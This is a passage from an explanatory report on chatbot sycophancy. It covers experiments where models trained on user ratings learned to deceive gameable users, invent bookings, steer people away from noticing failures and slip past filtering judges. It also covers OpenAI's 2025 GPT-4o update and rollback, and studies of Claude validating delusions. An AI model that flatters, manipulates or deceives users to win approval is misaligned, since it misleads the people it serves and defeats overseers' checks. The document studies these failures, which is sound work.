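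The second was a filter, in which GPT-4o-mini checked the conversations before each round of training and removed any where the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried a general instruction, a long list of written principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, though only slightly for bookings, and no version was clearly the best.

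The filter also changed how the booking model behaved. The model stopped inventing bookings and steered people away from making them. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The chatbot replied that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. A user who gets a false confirmation finds out when they turn up without a ticket, but someone who has decided to stay at home may never find out that the booking failed. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because the incentive survives each fix and the behaviour comes back in a form that is harder to spot.

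The filter failed for two reasons. In the booking and risky-choice settings, the judge often didn't flag gentle steering as harmful, even though it had been told for bookings that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one was deception. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the bad conversations, but the model learned from the ones that passed. For example, "one more ticket is understandable" and "please stop buying tickets" may both be harmless enough to keep, but if the first earns a better rating, the model learns to write more replies like it. By the end of the therapy training, the judge was rejecting nearly everything the model wrote.

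This second failure is more worrying because a company could remove every harmful example from its data and still train a harmful model. A judge that recognises harmful therapy replies during training could still block them before they reach users, but it would miss the subtler booking replies.

### How far the result carries

The weakest part of the experiment is the simulated raters. Each was a language model told what its user wanted to hear, and the researchers imposed a ranking to determine the thumbs because the simulated users were very bad at giving occasional thumbs themselves. Models can also learn the quirks of a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that a model trained with a highly predictable simulated user scored well in training, but one trained with a more varied user eventually did better when tested on a different simulator. Those tasks were practical, not pleas for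 reassurance, but Llama may likewise have learned partly how to please another copy of Llama.

Williams and colleagues reply that their raters don't need to resemble typical users. If a small minority of real people rate this way, the 2% result suggests that a model would learn to identify them. This defence is fair if those people are about as easy to recognise as the simulated ones. The researchers decided against a trial with real users because it would have been very expensive and possibly unethical in settings like these.

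Research with real people gives the experiment some indirect support. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises a study by Sabour and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Those advisers were following instructions and had not learned from ratings, so the study supports only the claim that real people can approve of advice that works against them. The closest test of the full process, including learning from ratings, was at Meta, where Han and colleagues trained a model on live users' heart reactions. Safety scores fell in both versions trained this way, but the obvious trick the model learned was saying goodbye too often, which is much less harmful than recommending drugs. However, Han and colleagues broke the live results down by type of conversation,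 and harm confined to a few users could easily go unnoticed in such figures.

Users also don't divide neatly into those who are gameable and those who aren't. At Carroll's talk, someone pointed out that a hungry person says yes to bacon he would normally avoid. Carroll answered that the simulation used character traits to fix each user's type. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) supports the questioner. It found that people's susceptibility varied with how a message used authority, urgency and similar pressures, and concluded that vulnerability isn't necessarily a fixed trait. This makes the problem larger, since Ruth may judge advice sensibly in most weeks and be gameable only while she is furious with her sister. It could also make gameability harder for a model to learn to detect, because the model would have to recognise a mood.

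Later work has most directly addressed the limit of small model size. Williams and colleagues themselves got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) then trained 11 older models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in the therapy, risky-choice and political settings, with half the users gameable in each. They measured how much more harmful each model became with gameable users than with the rest.

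Larger models were safer in the therapy setting, where the rank correlation between size and the harm gap was −0.84, but worse in the other two settings, where it was +0.81 and +0.72. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the risky-choice setting one step at a time. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the therapy result only after they also removed the differences in writing style that had shown which users were seeking validation. Larger models seem better at responding to an explicit sign that caution is needed, but also at detecting and exploiting a needy tone, which is the only cue an ordinary chatbot has when answering someone like Ruth.

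The protection in therapy came from safety training rather than size. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training became about as harmful there as the smallest chatbots. The training method probably mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same message and so can reinforce only what a model already says fairly often. The 2024 method picked the extremes from 160 different conversations, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to enter the training data.

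It was hard to predict which models would become harmful. Several that showed no harm gap at the start developed a large one. Of seven standard safety benchmarks, only a sycophancy test was much use as a predictor, mainly in the risky-choice setting. Eshuijs and colleagues relied on simulated users, and they leave open whether the effect of model size extends to the far larger models that companies now sell.

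## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what followed

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI published two explanations, and reporters later interviewed its staff, some of whom spoke anonymously. The accounts mostly agree but differ on how clearly people inside OpenAI had seen the problem before the launch.

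The update changed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. OpenAI had already revised the model's personality several times. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better timing in saving memories, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive" in conversation.

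Users soon began sharing ChatGPT's replies online. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT cited the thoughtfulness of their questions and answered, "you might actually be closer to that than you realize". The *Wall Street Journal* later quoted the exchange in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. On Reddit, someone proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. Willison (2025) quoted ChatGPT's reply, which called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius", and VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT also suggested investing $30,000. A third user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

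Screenshots like these are poor evidence of how often ChatGPT flattered people, because some users were baiting it and people tend to post the most ridiculous answers they get. But OpenAI conceded in its post of 2 May that, besides flattering people, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. A reply that praised Ruth's letter to her sister would have done at least two of those.

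By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to reverse the update. A full rollback would take about a day, so late that night staff first changed the system prompt, the instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. Willison published a comparison of the two versions, which showed that staff had replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with one to "engage warmly yet honestly" and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

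OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording, which Willison had at first blamed, wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The new instructions were a stopgap for a problem that came from training. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that system prompts are too blunt to steer something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully.

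On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a much more detailed one on 2 May.

### The cause, as OpenAI gave it

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, OpenAI said, the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

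In its second post, OpenAI explained that engineers had combined several candidate improvements in one update, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

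Changes that seem harmless individually can together make a model favour flattery. In an invented example, the primary signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.20. The thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 0.12, and two other changes favour it by 0.06 and 0.05. Tested alone, each change leaves the frank answer ahead by at least 0.08, but with all three in place, the flattering answer leads by 0.03. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but this could reveal the problem only if one of the evaluations measured flattery.

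Memory's role is less certain. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. OpenAI didn't publish the cases, but they give some support to the idea that a chatbot can flatter a person better when it has a record of her opinions.

Jang confirmed that nobody had set out to make the model flatter people. She called the overweighting of thumbs-up a mistake and recalled an earlier one, in which OpenAI tried to reduce its models' false statements and ended up with models that hedged compulsively. A company that now trained hard against flattery could likewise expect some other fault, such as coldness.

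OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment", and it remains incomplete. Neither post gives the weights of the signals. Engineers could measure how much the thumbs signal contributed by retraining the model without it and comparing the results, but the company has not reported doing so.

### How the update passed every check

OpenAI tested the update in four main ways before releasing it, and its second post is frank about how each of them failed.

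The update generally did well on the fixed sets of test problems, including those on the model's behaviour. None of them measured sycophancy as a condition of launch, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

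The safety evaluations were stricter, since a bad result could block a launch. They mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Ruth's request fits neither category, because she means no harm and is asking about a family quarrel. OpenAI also runs adversarial tests with outside experts for its most advanced models and its riskier new products, but it considered this update fairly subtle and didn't announce it prominently.

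The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI should have given that result less weight, because it had just trained the model to earn the same thumbs-up ratings that the test measured.

In the last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked with the model. Some reported that it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to a few people's impressions. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

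OpenAI's decision to trust the A/B test over its testers was understandable, because far more people took part in the test and companies sensibly distrust a handful of opinions. But a larger sample doesn't remove a bias towards flattery, and the testers' unease was the only evidence about the model's manner that didn't depend on users' approval.

People in the A/B test liked the new version, yet many others mocked it within days. One likely reason is that people who post complaints on X and Reddit aren't typical users. Another is that compliments may become grating with repetition, which a rating of a single reply can't show. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people's preference for relationship-seeking chatbots similarly shrank over time.

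Vote counts also don't measure how strongly people feel. If 60 people in 100 slightly prefer the new version and the other 40 strongly dislike it, the new version still wins 60 to 40. OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show in enough detail how sycophantic the model was.

### What staff told reporters

In November 2025 the *New York Times* published a longer account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, OpenAI compared many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained with a slightly different recipe. It picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, then tested these on some of its users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely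 to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. The team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, three employees recalled, but management still released HH.

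This account reports that the new version made users more likely to return daily. OpenAI's posts say that users liked it but don't mention this increase. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important yardstick for the people running ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected at the time because they were used to judging their work by how impressive it was.

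The *Times* also described the warning differently. OpenAI said a few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong, while the *Times* reported that the team had correctly identified the problem and named it. Both could be true if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but nobody had made it a formal part of the tests. People may also remember their objections as clearer than they were, especially after a public embarrassment. Still, three employees independently mentioned a place where the discussion happened, so OpenAI's account probably understates the warning.

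According to the reporters, the ChatGPT teams met on the Monday in an improvised war room to review what had gone into HH. The teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which matches OpenAI's public explanation.

### User preferences before the thumbs signal

In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that approval feedback had shaped GPT-4o since well before HH. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a shift within OpenAI from professionals' judgements of the replies towards users' one-click feedback. People involved in the training told the reporters that the company called its method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

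ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI used these users' choices, instead of paid raters', to train a reward model. One person explained that engineers could then "max out the score".

Before GPT-4o launched in 2024, versions trained heavily on this signal had shown little improvement in OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning. The company then placed one of these versions anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors put the same question to two models and pick the better answer. It did far better than staff had expected. In hindsight, this isn't surprising, because LM Arena measures much the same thing that LUPO rewards. But the result suggests that what people liked about GPT-4o had little to do with the abilities OpenAI was testing.

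The success encouraged engineers to keep using the signal in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. Executives also watched GPT-4o's effect on ChatGPT's daily user numbers. One person who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump", and executives celebrated the figures in company meetings.

The *Journal* does not report the size of the bump, and the total number of daily users also depends on what else a company releases or advertises that month. The reported result for HH is better evidence that this kind of training brings people back, because an A/B test compares similar users over the same period.

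In its August 2024 release notes, OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update that its users "tend to prefer". It said it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. In January 2025 it noted that GPT-4o had become more enthusiastic with emojis. A company that releases whatever users prefer before it can describe what has changed will find it hard to notice when users prefer an update partly because it flatters them.

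### Which version came back

OpenAI's posts do not name the version it restored. Later accounts disagree about which it was, but the release notes settle the question. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as a version from 20 November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was GG, from late March 2025, and the *Journal* also refers to a March version.

| Date | What OpenAI announced for GPT-4o |
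|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing and better handling of uploaded files |
| 29 January 2025 | More recent knowledge, better image analysis, more emojis |
| 27 March 2025 | Better coding and a better grasp of what users mean |
| 25 April 2025 | Changes to memory, problem-solving and conversation |
| 29 April 2025 | Reversal of "the most recent update" |

OpenAI reversed a single update and returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version", which means the one from 27 March. Returning to the November version would have required undoing three updates. The mistaken belief that OpenAI did this may have come from the version names it offers to outside developers, because the November version had a dated name there and the March version did not yet have one.

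The date matters because the March update was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Willison that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", which includes the March update, the one before April's. eWeek also traced the problem to the March update. CTV News reported that a user complained in late March that ChatGPT had stopped being cold but informative and now talked "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids".

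OpenAI told the public that the restored version, GG, was more balanced, which was true compared with HH. Staff told the *Times* that the company didn't go back further because GG had made gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose. Hundreds of millions of people therefore kept using a model that OpenAI's chief executive had described as too sycophantic, and GG was the default during months when some users suffered severe mental-health crises.

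The history of GG also complicates OpenAI's explanation. The company said it added the thumbs signal in the April update, so that signal can't explain flattery that was already there in March. LUPO is an obvious possible cause, since it rewarded answers that users preferred. But some sycophancy also appears in models before any preference training, and no public test separates the two causes. The rollback removed the excess that came with HH, but not whatever had caused GG.

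During the uproar, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it, and that later systems would flatter in ways that are harder to detect. GG drew some complaints, but nothing like the reaction that forced OpenAI to withdraw HH, which suggests that making flattery even modestly less crude could be enough.

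OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That spring it declared a "code orange", an internal alert, and put more staff and money into the problem, according to Schechner and colleagues. In August OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

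### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model. OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that the new model was available to all users. Gizmodo quoted OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and less prone to using unnecessary emojis. In OpenAI's tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%.

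For most people GPT-4o disappeared the same day. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview for the technology site *The Verge*, Turley told Heath that ordinary users found it confusing to choose between models and OpenAI wanted to spare them the choice. He said cost had nothing to do with the decision. The company kept the older models for people on its $200-a-month plan, but it had underestimated how many devoted users were on cheaper plans.

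Users protested at once. Heath read Reddit comments to Turley, including "I lost my friend overnight" and "I'm scared to talk to GPT-5 because it feels like cheating". Another user told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Platformer reported that the company spent the week reversing many of its launch decisions.

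Turley said he was surprised that people could feel so strongly about one model's personality. When someone called ChatGPT their only friend, he considered this a "side effect" rather than something he had wanted to build. Yet he planned to bring GPT-4o's warmth to GPT-5.

Heath asked why OpenAI would pay to run an old model when ChatGPT's usage was still growing. Turley answered that the data might not capture how its most devoted users felt, and that "near-term, metrics-driven decisions" usually ruin a product. OpenAI had trusted favourable figures over its own testers in April, but in August it gave way to complaints even though its figures were again favourable.

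However, listening to complaints is not a dependable safeguard against flattery. OpenAI withdrew a chatbot in April after the loudest users objected that it praised them too much, then brought one back in August after the loudest users objected to losing its validation. The two groups may well have been different people. Turley remarked on how polarised users were, with some passionate about GPT-4o and others just as sure that GPT-5 was better.

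About a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made its tone warmer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model would use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often. OpenAI reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI didn't explain how praising people's messages differs from flattering them.

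People did not start asking better questions that week, so if GPT-5 said "good question" more often, some of the extra praise must have gone to questions it would not have praised before. This is very mild flattery, and most people treat the phrase as a courtesy. But it shows that a company can add unearned praise without affecting the score on its own measure of sycophancy.

On 10 August, Altman also wrote publicly about the risks of such attachment. He said that most users can keep a clear line between reality and fiction but a small percentage cannot, and that if a user is mentally fragile and prone to delusion, OpenAI does not want its AI to reinforce that.

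### Code Orange and code red

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the *Times* that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". Turley told Heath that OpenAI has no particular incentive to maximise the time people spend in the product, since anyone can use it free and subscribe if they like it. This does differ from selling advertising by the minute, but a subscriber who stops visiting will probably cancel, so a company that depends on subscriptions still has a strong interest in bringing people back.

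In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set out several goals, including increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

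Staff could have pursued the goal without making ChatGPT more flattering, for example by making the service faster or adding useful features. But Turley had linked the competitive problem to the safer model's manner, and OpenAI had evidence from HH that a more validating manner made users more likely to return each day, so any team seeking the extra 5% would have known of at least one method that worked.

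OpenAI relaxed some of its caution in the same month. Altman announced in mid-October that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could soon choose between personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This choice may help someone who wants blunt criticism, but it also lets someone who craves validation pick a friendlier chatbot, even if OpenAI doesn't make it the default.

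In November OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, which it presented as warmer and more conversational. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. Despite the promised warmth, many users felt that the company was managing them, and they complained about its safety rules and its policy on which models they could use.

On Monday 1 December Altman raised the alert to a "code red". Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) attributed this to pressure from investors, users and Google, whose Gemini 3 model had just overtaken OpenAI's on LM Arena. Altman told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and focus on ChatGPT. His memo, quoted by Schechner and colleagues, listed "better use of user signals" as the first priority and gave the example "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

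Schechner and colleagues read this as an order to rely more on the kind of data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. The memo's wording leaves some doubt, because a company can also use ratings to find bugs or to learn which topics its model handles badly. But the example of LM Arena makes their reading more likely, because a model rises there when users choose its answers over another model's, and LUPO had trained GPT-4o to win such choices.

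According to the *Journal*, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. The company said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI balances feedback against expert review, safety systems and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

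This is a reasonable policy if the other signals are strong enough. But in April OpenAI had believed that its primary signal was limiting sycophancy, and learned otherwise only after the launch. By December it at least had tests for sycophancy, which could have caught an answer as crude as the one about the stick. Altman also wanted more personalisation, in which ChatGPT draws on past conversations and can mirror a user's tone. Flattery tailored to a user in this way is harder to find with a standard set of test questions.

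Despite the growth campaign, ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and the company was still struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In late October, users filled a live question session with pleas for GPT-4o, and Altman promised that paying adults would keep it for the time being. He said that some users really loved the model and that it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Outside developers could keep using the model in their own products for the moment.

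The reasons OpenAI gave in the announcement were that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had built the warmth people missed into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI did not mention harm. People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that officials had given a further reason in internal meetings: they had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move people to safer models.

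OpenAI didn't specify which user total it had used for the 0.1% figure, so the number of people is unclear. Fortune (2026) converted it to about 100,000, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. The *Journal* thought it could mean hundreds of thousands, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000.

The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could still use it. Only people paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If, for example, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. The remaining users were also probably the most attached, since anyone with a mild preference would have tired of the submenu.

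More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt the previous April, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona had made her more confident and comfortable.

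This is better evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up, because both of them were judging the chatbot's effect on their lives, not just whether they liked a reply. Still, neither could tell how they would have fared with a franker chatbot, and months of affirmation may have influenced how they saw both the chatbot and themselves. But people who loved GPT-4o were not necessarily all worse off for using it. A model that validates whatever a person is feeling may steady one user and mislead another, and OpenAI could not distinguish these cases using its measures of approval.

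OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner after retiring GPT-4o. In its release notes for 16 March 2026, it said it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in a newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant. Such phrases encourage users to send another message whether or not they need the answer. OpenAI did not explain how the model came to use them, so user signals may have played no part, but training the model to keep people chatting longer would have rewarded them.

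## What users approve of and how they fare afterwards

GPT-4o's admirers and critics could both point to sincere users, but ratings couldn't show who had benefited. To test whether people approve of replies that leave them worse off, researchers need a record of both their approval and what happened to them afterwards. Since 2025 several teams have collected such evidence from millions of real conversations and from experiments lasting up to four weeks. They found that users' approval doesn't always match how much they benefit, though for most people the gap is small.

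### What Claude's users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a chatbot disempowers people. In *Who's in Charge?*, they define disempowerment as leaving people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation could disempower the user. It comes in three types. Reality distortion potential is severe when Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let Claude decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential arises when users let Claude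 make decisions that depend on their values, such as what to write in a breakup message. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each type of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases among them. Most of the risk was in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software.

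When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it usually validated what the person already believed and seldom invented facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, as in Ruth's letter about her sister's motives. In some severe cases, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to endorse users' belief that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were plotting against them. Most users in the reality distortion group sought validation and built on it, and their claims tended to grow during the conversation.

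The 8% figure for relationship conversations measures the potential for disempowerment, so it doesn't show that Claude harmed 8% of the people who asked. The researchers' example of this potential is a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescription and much of what the patient knows about the illness, though most patients are better off for going. A chatbot that firmly tells someone that their partner is abusive would score as a risk to that person's value judgement, but it might be right. The model that rated the conversations couldn't check whether the chatbot was right, because it had only the transcript.

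Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Together these are about 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. The true number may be higher, because many people who regret a message won't return to the same chat to report it. But rates this low are sensitive to rating errors. In a validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but by that standard a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one count as agreement.

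The researchers compared disempowerment potential with approval in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The pattern held across subject areas, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because people rate chats about their love lives more kindly than failed attempts at code.

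The pattern partly reversed when a conversation contained signs of actual harm. When the transcript showed that users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. This is partly by definition, since the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. But when users had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average, because most of them still held it. Ruth, too, would have no reason to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot had convinced her that her sister was malicious.

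The comparison has two weaknesses. First, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker one. Second, people who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a self-selected minority, so their ratings don't show what Claude's users in general like. The second weakness hardly matters to a company deciding whether to train on these ratings, though, because the training data would come from that same minority.

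Trends are hard to interpret because users choose which conversations to rate. Among rated conversations, those with disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have validated people more. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or fewer programmers may have had errors to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in subjects can't fully explain the increase.

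Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour the same behaviour. They used one that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 3,600 test conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. When they used the reward model to select from up to 32 replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (best-of-N sampling), the share of disempowering replies hardly changed.

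By the covariance formula, when a trait has almost no correlation with reward, as here, training leaves it about as common as it was. So this reward model wouldn't have amplified the behaviour, as raw thumbs ratings might, but it wouldn't have trained it away either. However, the test was artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes gave different grades to replies with no apparent difference. Such errors would tend to hide any real preference.

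### After a single conversation

Researchers running an experiment decide who gets which reply and ask everyone to rate it, so they can learn things that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can't show. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

To measure how often chatbots take the user's side, the researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Newer models have replaced most of those chatbots, so the figure is out of date. The experiments are less dated because they depend on how people respond to being affirmed.

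In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with Reddit. In the third, participants recalled a fairly minor conflict of their own, such as one about leaving someone out, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the first version of the paper, posted under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half the participants and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the rest.

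The table shows how much the affirming reply changed people's answers, compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
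| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who discussed their own conflict with an affirming chatbot believed 25% more strongly that they were right and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more, both to be capable and to have integrity. These results come from a questionnaire given minutes later, but participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote to the other person. After a critical reply from the chatbot, 75% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

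In all three experiments, people preferred the adviser that made them less willing to repair a relationship. This is less surprising given that the alternative was a chatbot that condemned them. It is also hard to tell how much each chatbot contributed to the effect on their judgement. In the imagined quarrels, outside readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, so the affirming reply was misleading. But nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants were presumably in the right. The critical chatbot told them they were wrong too, which must account for part of the gap. An apology from someone who did nothing wrong also isn't always an improvement.

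Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group because, they explain, people often read neutral replies as approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

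Most of the difference between the groups in the *Science* experiments may have come from the critical chatbot, which pushed people to repair their relationships. Or the neutral chatbot in the later experiment may have sounded approving, so that both groups got much the same treatment. The teams also asked different questions. On either explanation, Ruth would probably be more willing to make peace with her sister after talking to a chatbot that challenged her than to one that praised her letter.

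### Whether people see through flattery

Adults know what flattery is and might enjoy it without believing it. If so, a thumbs-up for a flattering reply would be a poor measure of its quality, but the flattery would do the user little harm.

In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written all of them. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the reply lower, but the reply changed their view of the quarrel just as much. The effect was also no weaker when the reply was cool and machine-like instead of warm and chatty.

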